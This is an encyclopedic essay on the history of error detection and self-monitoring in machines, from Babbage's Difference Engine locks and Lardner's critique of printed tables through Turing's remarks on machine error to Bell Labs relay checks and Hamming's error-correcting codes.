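# Error detection and self-monitoring in machines, from Babbage's engines to language models

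## What it means for a machine to make an error

Error detection in computing means finding out that a machine has entered a wrong state or produced a wrong result. Self-monitoring is the part of error detection that a machine performs on itself while it runs. Designers of calculating machines in the 1820s wanted printed tables free of wrong digits, and the builders of telephone equipment, aircraft computers and accounting systems later added checks suited to their own fields. Learned systems, whose behaviour engineers fit to examples instead of writing it out as rules, have changed the problem because they can give a wrong answer while every part works as intended. Any check needs something to compare the machine's output with, and the check itself, whether a device, a program or a person, can also go wrong and so needs checking too.

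### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a widely used set of definitions, drawing on more than two decades of committee work on the vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie in a worn part, in a design, or in something that reaches the system from outside.

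An imaginary billing machine stores each decimal digit on four relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. The relays stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the digit is the sum of those that are closed, so 3 is stored by closing the 2 and the 1. One day the contacts of the 4 relay in the tens place weld shut, which is a fault. The fault has no effect while the tens digit is 4, 5, 6 or 7, because the relay should be closed anyway, and Avižienis and colleagues call a fault in this condition dormant. Then a customer's account comes to 35 pounds. The stuck relay adds 4 to the tens digit, so the machine stores 7 instead of 3, and this wrong digit is an error. It has no effect outside the machine if the next calculation overwrites it before the printer reads it. Otherwise the machine prints a bill for 75 pounds, and sending out that wrong bill is a failure.

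The chain can continue. If a bank collects the payment automatically, the wrong bill is an external fault for the bank, and the wrong balance it causes is an error.

People sometimes disagree about whether a machine has failed. The usual test is whether the result matches the specification, an advance definition of a correct result. But Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system was meant to do, because the specification may contain a fault. A billing machine can follow its written tariff exactly and still charge people an amount that nobody intended. Users may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable".

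### Detection, correction and tolerance

An error is detected when something signals it, and latent until then. A wrong result that reaches the user without an alarm is a silent error. Detection nearly always relies on redundancy: extra digits, parts, programs or time that a perfect machine would not need.

The billing machine has a little accidental redundancy. Four relays have sixteen possible combinations, but only ten represent digits, so an engineer could wire up a lamp that lights on any of the other six. If the 4 relay is stuck on, 8 becomes 12 and 9 becomes 13, which light the lamp. But 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are valid digits, so the lamp stays dark. If all ten digits are equally common, the fault produces an error in six cases out of ten, and the lamp detects two of those six. Its coverage, which Avižienis and colleagues define as the probability that a protective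 technique works given that an error has occurred, is therefore one third.

A second set of relays holding the same digit would catch all six cases if a comparator lit the lamp whenever the two sets disagreed, provided that the same relay did not stick in both. The comparator could not correct the error, because a disagreement does not show which set is right. Correction requires more redundancy, such as a third set and a majority vote, or a code whose extra digits identify the position of the wrong digit.

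Fault tolerance is the wider aim of keeping the service correct while a fault is present. In the 2004 scheme, it consists of error detection followed by recovery. The machine can return to a state it saved before the error and try again, move forward to a new state from which it can continue, or use its redundancy to compensate for the error. Afterwards it may locate the faulty part and switch it out. Some designs compensate all the time, whether or not an error has been detected, which is called masking. The drawback is that masking can hide a loss of protection. With three sets of relays and a vote, the bills stay right after one relay sticks, so nobody notices that the next stuck relay can spoil a bill. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with detection.

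De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, stresses that a fault-tolerant program is as defenceless as any other against faults outside its fault model, the set of faults its designers planned for. Three sets of relays do not protect against a wrong tariff, because all three will store the same wrong value. They also help little if the relays come from one bad batch and all weld shut in the same hot summer. Engineers call it correlated failure when supposedly independent parts fail on the same occasion more often than they would by chance.

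### Turing's answer to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes

A machine can give a wrong answer even when nothing in it is broken. Turing described such errors in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while replying to a list of things people said no machine would ever do, which included making mistakes.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had developed the theory of universal computing machines in the 1930s, found this claim curious. He first interpreted it in terms of his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. On this reading, the interrogator could set some sums and identify the machine by its accuracy. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after half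 a minute, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error*, Turing probably planted the mistake for alert readers. This seems likely, though he did not comment on the sum.

Turing thought the claim rested on a confusion between two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning, like the one caused by the stuck relay, happen when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions with no physical parts to fail. An abstract machine can be written down as a table that gives the next state for each state and input. A sequence of states that departed from the table would belong to a different machine, so an abstract machine is by definition incapable of errors of functioning. Turing granted that in this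 sense machines never make mistakes.

Errors of conclusion arise only once people attach a meaning to the output. If a machine types equations or English sentences, it can follow its table exactly and still type something false. Turing's crudest example is a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" over and over. His more serious example is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, or generalising from observed cases. "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results," he wrote.

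Turing did not argue the point further, but the reason is that a finite set of cases fits many general rules, which give different answers for cases outside the set. The machine has to choose one rule, and nothing in the cases guarantees that it holds elsewhere. Better engineering cannot provide that guarantee, because the missing information is out in the world. A particular machine may avoid errors for a long time by luck. Turing's own example was English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He suspected that popular beliefs about the limits of machines had formed in the same way, because people had seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines must be like that.

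Programming mistakes fit neither of his headings neatly. A machine that obeys a wrong instruction has not malfunctioned electrically, so the wrong total it prints looks like an error of conclusion. Yet a programmer can find and correct the instruction, and nobody can do that for a reasonable guess that turns out false despite good evidence. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the wrong instruction is a fault like any other, one that a person introduced during development.

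That vocabulary is harder to apply to learned systems. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017), an essay in the form of a classroom dialogue, discusses a case from January 2016, when Google Translate, working from Ukrainian into Russian, began to render Russia as "Mordor" and the name of the Russian foreign minister as "sad little horse". No programmer had chosen these words, which mirrored the language of some Ukrainians after the annexation of Crimea. One pupil denies that this was a real error, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another answers that the actual specification must have been to translate well and accurately, and the first replies that this is closer to a marketing slogan. A third observes that nobody quite knows when a specification is complete, and that "Mordor" was recognized as a bad translation of Russia only after the program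 had produced it.

In Turing's terms, the translation was an error of conclusion, whatever one thinks of the code, because readers took it to mean something and that meaning was wrong. This settles part of the dispute. For a learned system, it makes sense to count as an error any output that differs from the right or desired one, whether or not anybody can identify a fault. This definition doesn't establish what an engineer could have compared the translation with beforehand.

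Turing also thought that intelligence might require a readiness to err. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he told the London Mathematical Society in a lecture on 20 February 1947, according to Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He was drawing on theorems in mathematical logic, which he explained in his 1950 paper. A digital computer with unlimited storage, set up to answer yes-or-no questions, will answer some wrongly or never answer them. Forbidding wrong answers therefore leaves some questions unanswered, whereas a designer who allows them may get guesses that are mostly right.

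Around 1951, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing claimed that machines that closely simulate the human mind would "make mistakes at times" but would produce true statements more often than false ones. He added that requiring a machine to produce every true statement eventually would not be enough, since a machine that printed all possible statements would meet that requirement. On this view, one judges a machine by its error rate, which cannot be determined from a single answer.

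### What early users expected of their programs

The people who ran the first electronic computers dealt daily with errors of functioning, which philosophers could leave out of the discussion. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (De Florio and Blondia, 2015) quotes a history of the ENIAC, an early American computer, that describes long down times and short error-free runs in 1947. Even in its last six years of use, the ENIAC ran without trouble for only about 100 hours a week, about 60 per cent of the time.

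Hardware faults became infrequent in time, and it was natural for early writers on computing to expect the same of coding errors, which in fact remained common. Petricek, drawing on the historian Mark Priestley, quotes a typical comment from about 1949, in which a writer named Miller said that both could be "expected, in time, to become infrequent". Charles Babbage had been just as confident in the nineteenth century about the cards that were to direct his Analytical Engine.

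Maurice Wilkes headed the computer laboratory at Cambridge, where his machine, the EDSAC, first ran on 6 May 1949. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, he realized within about six weeks, while developing his first application program, that he would spend a good part of his remaining life finding errors in his own programs. Some instructions were missing from the program and others were in the wrong order, according to Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999). The keypunch was on the floor below the computer, so every correction meant a trip downstairs. Wilkes recalled that "the realization came over me with full force" on one of these trips.

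Wilkes's story rests on memory, but work from the time supports it. Spinellis, in *Debugging had to be discovered!*, traced the best-known version to a recorded talk of 1979, although web pages commonly date the words to 1949. On 24 June 1949, seven weeks after the EDSAC first ran, Turing spoke at the machine's inaugural conference about how to make sure that a long program is right (*Checking a large routine*, 1949). The published version of his talk contained several transcription errors, and F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones published a corrected text in 1984 as "An early program proof". Two of Wilkes's research students also built tools for finding mistakes. David Wheeler wrote a routine that printed out a region of the memory after a program had gone wrong, and Stanley Gill wrote one that carried out a suspect program in place of the hardware and printed diagnostic information as it went.

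By 1975 Brian Randell, who later co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, had observed that component failures mattered less as parts improved, while software faults had become more common as programs grew larger and more complex. De Florio and Blondia, who quote him, also cite a finding that software faults caused 81 per cent of outages in American switching systems in 1992.

### First-order checks and second-order monitoring

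The lamp on the billing machine, the duplicate relays and the proof of a routine are all first-order checks, which test a result against a standard that somebody set in advance, whether a code, a duplicate or a specification. Such checks can be laborious, and software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the problem of deciding whether an output meets its specified conditions. But if a clear standard exists, the result either meets it or does not.

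There is often no such standard for errors of conclusion. For example, nobody has a list of correct translations for every sentence that people will type next year. The alternative is to judge how far to trust a system's judgements, or the checks on them, and this is second-order monitoring. The term has no settled meaning in the literature and can refer to three activities. A system may estimate its own correctness, as when a program that reads handwriting attaches a probability to each digit. People may track a system's error rate statistically, checking a sample of its answers to see how many were wrong and whether the share is rising. Or a person or another program may judge the system's answers, and because this monitor is also fallible, it needs checking too.

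These activities depend on one another. A program's estimate that an answer is 90 per cent likely to be right is informative only if about nine in ten answers with that estimate are right, and checking this requires statistical monitoring. That monitoring requires someone to learn the right answers eventually, by a method that may also be fallible.

The psychological source of the idea is a 1990 paper by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens on what people know about their own memory. They separated an object level, where remembering happens, from a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. They called the flow of information up to the meta level monitoring, and the flow of instructions back down control. A woman who cannot recall a name but feels sure she would recognise it is monitoring her memory, though the feeling can mislead her. If she keeps searching because of it, she is exercising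 control. Turing had imagined a comparable loop in 1950. He wrote that a machine might observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to serve some purpose better, in which case its errors could help to train it as well as count against it.

Engineers also have to deal with fallible monitors. Avižienis and colleagues note that a detecting mechanism can fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. The comparator on the billing machine may light its lamp for no reason, or the lamp may burn out. They call fault tolerance "a recursive concept" because the mechanisms that provide it also need protection from faults, such as replicated voters and self-checking checkers. Confidence in testing raises the same difficulty, which they call "the assessment of the assessment". Testers learn how a system behaves in the situations they thought to try, but establishing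 precisely how well those situations represent real use would take more knowledge than is generally achievable. An engineer can add a second monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second, but eventually somebody has to rely on a monitor that nothing checks. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and say the acceptance may be explicit, even part of a contract, or unthinking.

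## Babbage's engines and the promise of error-free tables

In the early nineteenth century a computer was a person who did calculations. Astronomers, navigators, surveyors and bankers used printed tables of the computers' results, because looking up a logarithm was much quicker than working one out. One person calculated each figure, another copied it out for the printer, and a compositor set it in loose metal type, which could still fall out of place while a pressman was inking the page.

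In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage and his friend John Herschel, an astronomer, were checking tables for the newly formed Astronomical Society. Two human computers had worked out the figures separately, and their results kept disagreeing. In the version historians like to quote, Babbage exclaimed that he wished to God steam had done the calculations. In *Automatic Computation*, the historian of computing Doron Swade traces this version to the last of Babbage's three accounts, the only one with direct speech. The earliest, from 1822, leaves open which man made the suggestion. In Collier and MacLachlan's *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, Herschel replies that he thinks it might be possible. By June 1822 Babbage had built a small model, and he promised the astronomers a machine that would exclude "the possibility of error in any printed copy".

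The fullest contemporary complaint about errors in tables is *The calculating engine*, an article in the Edinburgh Review of July 1834. Project Gutenberg's edition names Babbage as the author, but *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889), a collection edited by his son, credits Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science. Lardner took 40 volumes of tables at random from a private library of 140 and counted the errors acknowledged in their own lists of corrections. He found over 3,700, or more than ninety per volume.

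Somebody had already found these errors, so a careful user could correct them. Lardner argued that many more must have escaped notice on pages of nothing but figures. Swade points out that Lardner ignored how mistakes in tables were corrected over decades of use. But Lardner had good evidence that checking was difficult. Before Babbage published his own table of logarithms, readers compared the proofs with several older tables, one number at a time. They found 32 errors in the last sheets before the printer cast the plates, and eight more afterwards.

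Published corrections to mathematical tables could also contain errors. The Nautical Almanac for 1832 listed corrections for nineteen errors in Taylor's logarithms, a standard work published in 1792. One of those corrections was wrong, and the next year's almanac introduced a larger error in trying to fix it.

### People who agreed on a wrong answer

People usually checked a table by comparing it with another and trusting any number on which the two agreed. This assumed that two human computers would rarely make the same mistake. Lardner showed that the assumption was unsafe, even when the computers had never seen each other's work.

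Some tables agreed only because their makers had copied earlier ones. When the national survey of Ireland needed very accurate logarithms, a comparison of existing tables found six errors shared by several apparently independent works. The same six errors appeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, in others from Paris, Avignon, Berlin and Florence, and in a Chinese set belonging to the Royal Society. Lardner traced them to Vlacq's logarithms of 1628. He inferred that one error arose when the type for a 4 and an 8 stuck to the inking balls and a pressman put each back in the other's place.

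Human computers who worked separately also agreed on wrong answers. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the calculation of a vast set of tables for the French Republic, had at least two people calculate each number and accepted the result if they agreed. Lardner reports that many times three or more of them returned the same wrong result.

Lardner's most detailed case is the star χ Cephei, in a catalogue published by the Astronomical Society. Two people calculated its right ascension (the celestial counterpart of longitude) and got the same wrong figure. The official who examined the catalogue missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and repeated the calculation, but he got the same wrong figure. He noticed his slip only when he went over the work a second time. Lardner wrote that in such cases falsehood "assumes that character of consistency, which is regarded as the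 exclusive attribute of truth".

Lardner did not explain why people working separately made the same mistakes, but his analysis of Taylor's logarithms suggests a reason. In eighteen of the nineteen errors, the human computer had either forgotten to carry a one to the next column or carried a one when none was due. If certain steps in a calculation are easy to get wrong, separate people will tend to go wrong at the same steps. This is called correlated failure, and it later affected separately written programs too. Lardner thought separate computation was a stronger check when the computers used different methods, but he denied that it could guarantee accuracy.

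### How the Difference Engine made a table

Babbage designed his first machine, the Difference Engine, to take people out of both the calculating and the typesetting. It used the method of differences, which produces many tables by repeated addition. With cubes, for example, subtracting each cube from the next gives the first differences, doing the same with those gives the second differences, and one more round gives a third difference that is always 6.

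| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Cube after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | 6 | 126 |
| 6 | 216 | 127 | 42 | 6 | 219 |
| 7 | 343 | 169 | 48 | 6 | 349 |
| 8 | 512 | 217 | 54 | 6 | 522 |

The process also works in reverse. Given the first row, a machine can produce every later row without multiplying, by adding to each number the one on its right. For example, 1 + 7 gives the next cube, 8, while 7 + 12 gives the next first difference, 19, and 12 + 6 gives the next second difference, 18. For logarithms and other functions that no such rule fits exactly, the last difference stays constant over a long stretch of the table, but not all of it. An attendant then has to reset it by hand, and Babbage provided a bell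 that rang when this was needed.

The engine holds each number on a column of toothed wheels, one for each digit. It uses a separate movement for carrying, a step where human computers easily made mistakes. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0 during an addition, it releases a catch, and the next part of the cycle pushes the neighbouring wheel forward by one. The engine then sets steel punches to match the finished number and stamps it into a copper plate. The plate is a mould for casting printing plates, so nobody has to copy the number or set it in type.

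The last column of the table shows what happens if the machine makes a single error. Suppose the second difference in the third row becomes 25 instead of 24. The next cube is still right, but the one after that is 1 too large, and the following three are too large by 3, 6 and 10. Lardner wrote that, because errors spread in this way, one could check a long run by calculating only its last number by other means. If the result matches the engine's figure, all the numbers before it must be right, because any earlier error would have made the last one wrong.

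His reasoning is sound for most single errors of calculation, but he overstated it by claiming that an error in any number of the table would grow. An error in a difference does grow, but one in the cube column alone makes every later cube wrong by the same amount. Checking the final value reveals both kinds of error, unless a second error cancels the first. It does not reveal a figure misprinted halfway down the page by a damaged punch, because the engine does not calculate from what it has printed. Nor does it verify anything before the last adjustment by hand, as Lardner acknowledged.

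The check also depends on the method of calculation. Lardner describes a trigonometric work of 1596, the *Opus Palatinum*, in which the first cotangent was wrong in its last nine places. The method used made the error shrink from one number to the next until it vanished on the eighty-sixth page, so a correct number on a later page would not have shown that the earlier ones were correct.

### Locks that stop the engine

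A jolt or a worn part could leave a wheel between two digits, such as 4 and 5, and the next addition would start from there. Babbage therefore added mechanisms solely to correct the wheels' positions or stop the machine, so that the engine would "either calculate rightly, or not at all". In one arrangement that Lardner describes, a spring presses a roller into the hollow between two curved surfaces. If a part is slightly out of place, the roller pushes it back. A larger displacement leaves the roller balanced on the crest of a curve, and it then either throws the part back into position or locks the whole machine.

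In Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine that Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849, a wedge enters between two teeth of each figure wheel at certain points in each cycle. According to Swade, it straightens a wheel that is slightly out of line and then holds it still. If the wheel is more than 2¼ degrees out, the wedge hits the edge of a tooth and the engine jams, so an error that would have gone unnoticed stops the machine instead. This suited the making of tables, since a few lost days did less harm than a wrong logarithm that stayed in print for two centuries.

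The wedge detects only whether a wheel is in one of the ten positions that stand for digits, not whether the digit is correct. A wheel that has moved exactly one digit too far is still in a valid position, so the wedge slides in as usual. The lamp on the billing machine had the same weakness.

Babbage never completed any of his engines. Work on the first engine stopped in 1833, after a dispute with his engineer, and the government abandoned it in 1842. Swade, in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* (1993), recounts how he and his colleagues at the Science Museum in London built the calculating part of Difference Engine No. 2 from the original drawings. At first it kept jamming, and the team had to develop ways of tracing the cause, because a jam showed that a part was out of place but not which one. On 29 November 1991 the engine completed its first full-scale calculation, a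 table of 100 values, and it had made no errors by the time Swade wrote.

The locks could not protect against errors in Babbage's design. The foreword to *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2* (Swade, 1996), a technical description, lists omissions, redundant parts and design errors in the drawings, one of them central to the engine's operation. The 1993 article explains that the carrying mechanism could not have worked as drawn, and that the figure wheels turned in the wrong direction. Babbage had also included no way to lock the columns once an operator had set the starting values, so setting up the engine could corrupt them. The locks would not detect a wrong starting value if the wheels were properly seated, although Lardner's check on the final number should reveal it.

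### The wrong logarithm card

The Analytical Engine, which Babbage refined from 1834 until his death in 1871, was to be a general-purpose machine. Punched cards, like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom, would direct its operations, and other cards would hold numbers. James MacCullagh, a professor in Dublin, asked Babbage what the machine would do if it needed a logarithm in the middle of a calculation. Babbage gives his answer in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), using the logarithm of 2303 as the example.

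The engine rings a bell, stops and displays the number 2303. An attendant takes the card for 2303 from a drawer and puts it into the machine. The card has eleven columns, and the number of holes in each column gives a digit. Four columns give 2303, and the other seven give 3622939, the decimal part of its logarithm. The engine subtracts the card's four-digit number from 2303. If the remainder is zero, it accepts the logarithm and resumes its work. If the attendant has brought the card for 2308 by mistake, the remainder is not zero, so the engine rings a louder bell, stops again and shows the words "Wrong tabular number". It will not continue until it has the right card.

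MacCullagh asked why a machine that could recognise the right logarithm needed anybody to fetch it. Babbage delayed his answer for a few days, and by then the astronomer Friedrich Bessel and the mathematician Carl Jacobi had thought of the same question. In fact, the engine tests only the card's label, and the digits of the logarithm, 3622939, play no part in the subtraction. A card with the right label and the logarithm 3622938 would also leave a remainder of zero, and the engine would use the wrong figure without sounding an alarm.

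Babbage considered the test sufficient because the engine would have computed and punched the cards itself, which would make them "entirely free from error". If they were, only the attendant could cause a wrong card to be used, and comparing labels would always detect his mistake. But the comparison can't detect an error in the original calculation, a faulty punch or a card torn in the drawer. A full test would have to recalculate the logarithm, which would make the table unnecessary. Babbage thought the engine would probably be fast enough to do without tables anyway.

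### How far Babbage trusted machinery

In *Automatic Computation*, Swade attributes much of the emphasis on errors to Lardner. This revises the usual story that Babbage set out to abolish human error and believed that machines could not make mistakes, the first half of which Swade himself told in 1993. Early in 1834 Lardner toured the industrial cities of northern England, lecturing on the Difference Engine. His hosts objected that the subject was too hard for their audiences, so he played down the mathematics and dramatized the faulty tables. The Edinburgh Review article was a write-up of the lectures. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* gives a similar account of the tour.

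Babbage's own early papers focus less on errors. Swade counts five from the second half of 1822, four of which explore what the engine could do for mathematics, such as solving an equation by trying successive whole numbers until the result column read zero. The fifth, an open letter to the president of the Royal Society, makes the strongest case about errors. Babbage wrote it to win support for a full-sized machine.

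This corrects the story's emphasis more than its substance. Swade accepts that faulty tables gave Babbage the idea, and Babbage's promise about printed copies came twelve years before Lardner's article. Baily's *On Mr. Babbage's new machine, for Calculating and Printing Mathematical Tables*, which the Philosophical Magazine reprinted in 1824, also gave producing tables as the machine's purpose. Babbage was still collecting examples of faulty tables in 1864. Hansen's tables of the Moon, published at government expense in 1857, came with a list of 155 errors, and by 1862 more than 350 were known.

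Swade's other correction matters more for the history of error detection. Babbage thought that a machine's designer had to make it secure, which he did with locks. He did not assume that a machine was infallible because it was made of metal. He also advised astronomers to have the engine compute important constants by several different methods "until frequent practice shall have confirmed our belief in the infallibility of mechanism". Lardner had recommended the same comparison of independent results for human computers. Babbage's advice is hard to reconcile with his declaring the logarithm cards free from error in advance.

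Babbage was even more relaxed about the cards that would direct the engine's operations, in effect its programs. Someone would work out three or four simple cases and compare them with the engine's results. If they agreed, he wrote in a passage that Petricek quotes, it was "scarcely possible that there can be any error among the cards". This is fairly reasonable for a short formula, because every card takes part in every trial and a wrong one will usually spoil the answer. The choice of cases still matters, since a trial with 2 and 2 gives 4 whether a card specifies addition or multiplication.

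The Analytical Engine was also meant to choose between sets of cards according to its own results, for example by moving on to the next set when a number changed sign. A simple test case might therefore never reach a set that contained a mistake. Lardner had described a comparable feature of the Difference Engine, which an operator could set up to follow one rule for a long time and then switch to another. In one demonstration it counted up in ones to 100,000,000 and then produced 100,010,002. The change was deliberate, but testing a few small numbers could not have revealed it.

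Babbage's own work also needed checking. When Ada Lovelace was preparing her notes on the Analytical Engine, he offered to save her trouble by doing the algebra for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence she used as an example. He recalled that she sent it back because she had found a grave mistake in it.

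## Bell Labs relay computers and the first error-correcting code

Babbage's locks stopped his engine when a wheel stood between two digits, but they could not detect a wheel that had moved to the wrong digit. In the 1940s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, found a way to store digits that exposed most such errors. They built their computers from the kind of relays that connected telephone calls.

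A piece of dust between two relay contacts can break a circuit and then shake loose after a few cycles, after which the relay works normally, according to *Number, Please*, a chapter on Bell Labs in *Reckoners*. Vacuum tubes and mechanical parts usually stay broken when they fail, so an engineer can find them. Operators of the first Bell Labs machine, the Model I, began and ended each day by running problems with known answers. If an answer was wrong, they had to discard all the work since the last test, because they couldn't tell when the failure had occurred. Even a right answer didn't prove the earlier work was correct, since dust might have come and gone between tests. From the Model II of 1943 onwards, the engineers therefore added circuits that checked the digits throughout a calculation and stopped the machine if something was wrong.

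### Digits that expose a failed relay

The Model V was the largest of these machines, a ten-ton computer with about 9,000 relays. Bell Labs built two, one for an aeronautical laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia and the other for the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen in Maryland.

The Model V stored each decimal digit on seven relays in bi-quinary code. One group of two relays stood for 0 and 5, and another group of five stood for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To store a 7, for example, the machine closed the 5 relay in the first group and the 2 relay in the second. One circuit checked that exactly two of the seven relays were closed, and another checked that exactly one was closed in each group. If dust disabled the 2 relay, the second group had no relay closed and the machine stopped. If the 4 relay stuck closed, the second group had two relays closed and the machine also stopped.

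In bi-quinary code, a wrong digit could go undetected only if one relay failed to close while another in the same group closed by mistake. Dust alone could not cause this, because it only prevents circuits from closing. The imaginary billing machine, with four relays per digit, had a lamp that detected a third of the errors caused by a single stuck relay. Bi-quinary digits exposed all such errors but needed three more relays each.

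Telephone engineers had a more compact code of the same type. There are ten ways to choose two relays out of five, so each choice can stand for one decimal digit, and any single failure leaves one or three relays on instead of two. E. G. Andrews of Bell Labs listed each machine's codes in a paper in the AIEE's *Review of Electronic Digital Computers* (1952), the proceedings of a December 1951 conference of American electrical and radio engineers. His table gives two-out-of-five codes for the Models III and IV, and bi-quinary and a three-out-of-five code, which works in the same way, for the Model V. Andrews wrote that the engineers believed a single failure of any kind would stop the machine, and that most combinations of failures would too.

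### The lost weekends

The checks were needed often. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming (1950) reported that the Aberdeen machine, which had 8,900 relays in its two linked processors, had two or three relay failures a day in its early period, or about one for every two or three million relay operations. At that rate, a given relay failed only about once in ten years, but a calculation that depended on thousands of relays was likely to be interrupted within hours.

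During the day an operator could usually find the fault and restart the machine in 15 to 20 minutes. At night and at weekends the machine ran unattended, and when a check failed, it abandoned the problem and started another that was waiting. *Number, Please* concludes that the Model V had almost no down-time, which is fair as a description of the machine, although people whose problems it abandoned were still left without results.

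According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Richard Wesley Hamming*, Hamming came in one Monday in 1947 expecting results from a relay computer that had started running in New York on Friday evening. It had failed early in the run, and he had nothing to give the colleagues who were waiting for answers. If a machine could detect an error, he asked himself, "why can't it locate where it is" and change the relay back? He soon had a method for doing this, and he thought of a better one some months later while riding in the laboratory's mail car from New Jersey to New York.

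This account comes from a 1993 magazine profile, so its details rely on a memory more than forty years old. Hamming's 1950 paper does not mention the episode, but it gives the same reason for the work: the self-checking circuits kept errors out of the results, but computations frequently stopped when nobody was there. Hamming also cited a June 1949 note by M. J. E. Golay as the only earlier publication on error correction he knew of.

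### Parity

A bi-quinary digit always has two relays on, and any single failure makes that number odd. Checking that the number is even is therefore enough to detect a single failure, and the same check works for any string of 0s and 1s if one digit is added. In this method, which Hamming called a parity check, the circuit that sends or stores the string sets the extra digit so that the total number of 1s is even. For example, it adds a 0 to 1100, which already has two 1s, and a 1 to 1101, which has three. The circuit that receives the string counts the 1s again, and an odd total means an error.

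One check digit can serve a string of any length, but a longer string is more likely to contain two errors, which make the total even again, so the parity check misses them. Hamming gave figures for an extreme case, a string long enough to contain one error on average. With one error per thousand digits, for instance, the string would be a thousand digits long. It arrives intact about 37 per cent of the time and contains exactly two errors about 18 per cent of the time.

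A failed parity check also does not show which digit is wrong. Hamming solved this by using several parity checks, each covering a different set of positions. He chose the positions so that every possible single error would make a different combination of checks fail.

Counting the possible outcomes gives the number of checks required. Each check either passes or fails, so *k* checks have 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible outcomes. One outcome must mean that there is no error, and each position in the string needs its own outcome to identify an error there. With *m* data digits and *k* check digits, there are *m* + *k* positions, so 2<sup>*k*</sup> must be at least *m* + *k* + 1. For four data digits, two checks are too few, because they have four outcomes and the code would need seven. Three checks have exactly the eight outcomes needed, so the full string has seven digits, four for data and three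 for checking.

### How the seven-digit code finds an error

Hamming put the check digits in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the checks can be named after those positions. Every whole number from 1 to 7 can be made in exactly one way by adding some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4, using each at most once. Each position is covered by the checks whose numbers add up to it. Position 5 is covered by checks 4 and 1, because 4 + 1 = 5, and position 7 is covered by all three.

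| Position | In binary | Contents | Covered by | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | check digit | check 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 010 | check digit | check 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | data | checks 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | check digit | check 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 101 | data | checks 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | data | checks 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | data | checks 1, 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

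The last two columns show Hamming's own example, the number 12. Its binary digits, 1100, go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Positions 3 and 5 each have a 1, so the total is already even and position 1 gets a 0. Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, where only position 3 has a 1, so position 2 gets a 1 to make the total even. Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, where only position 5 has a 1, so position 4 also gets a 1. The complete string is 0111100.

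Suppose the digit in position 5 changes on the way, so that 0111000 arrives. The receiving circuit repeats the checks:

- Check 1 finds a single 1, in position 3. The total is odd and the check fails.
- Check 2 finds 1s in positions 2 and 3. The total is even and the check passes.
- Check 4 finds a single 1, in position 4, and fails.

Checks 1 and 4 have failed, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the error is in position 5. Hamming wrote the results from right to left, with a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each pass, which gives 101, or 5 in binary. The circuit changes the 0 in position 5 back to a 1, and the calculation continues.

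The method works because an error in position 5 makes only the checks that cover that position fail, and Hamming had assigned the checks so that the numbers of those checks, 1 and 4, add up to 5. It also locates errors in the check digits, since only check 4 fails if the digit in position 4 is wrong.

### Distance, and what happens with two errors

In the second half of his paper, Hamming described codes geometrically. He defined the distance between two strings of equal length, now called the Hamming distance, as the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 0111100 and 0111000 are at distance 1. Each error changes a string by a distance of 1, so the protection a code can give depends on the smallest distance between any two of its valid strings.

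At a minimum distance of 2, which simple parity achieves, one error always produces an invalid string, so a circuit can detect it. The circuit cannot correct the error, because the invalid string may be equally close to several valid ones. At a minimum distance of 3, one error leaves the string one step from the original and at least two steps from every other valid string, so the circuit can correct it by choosing the nearest valid string. At a minimum distance of 4, the circuit can still correct one error, and it can also detect two errors without trying to correct them, because they leave the string at least two steps from every valid one.

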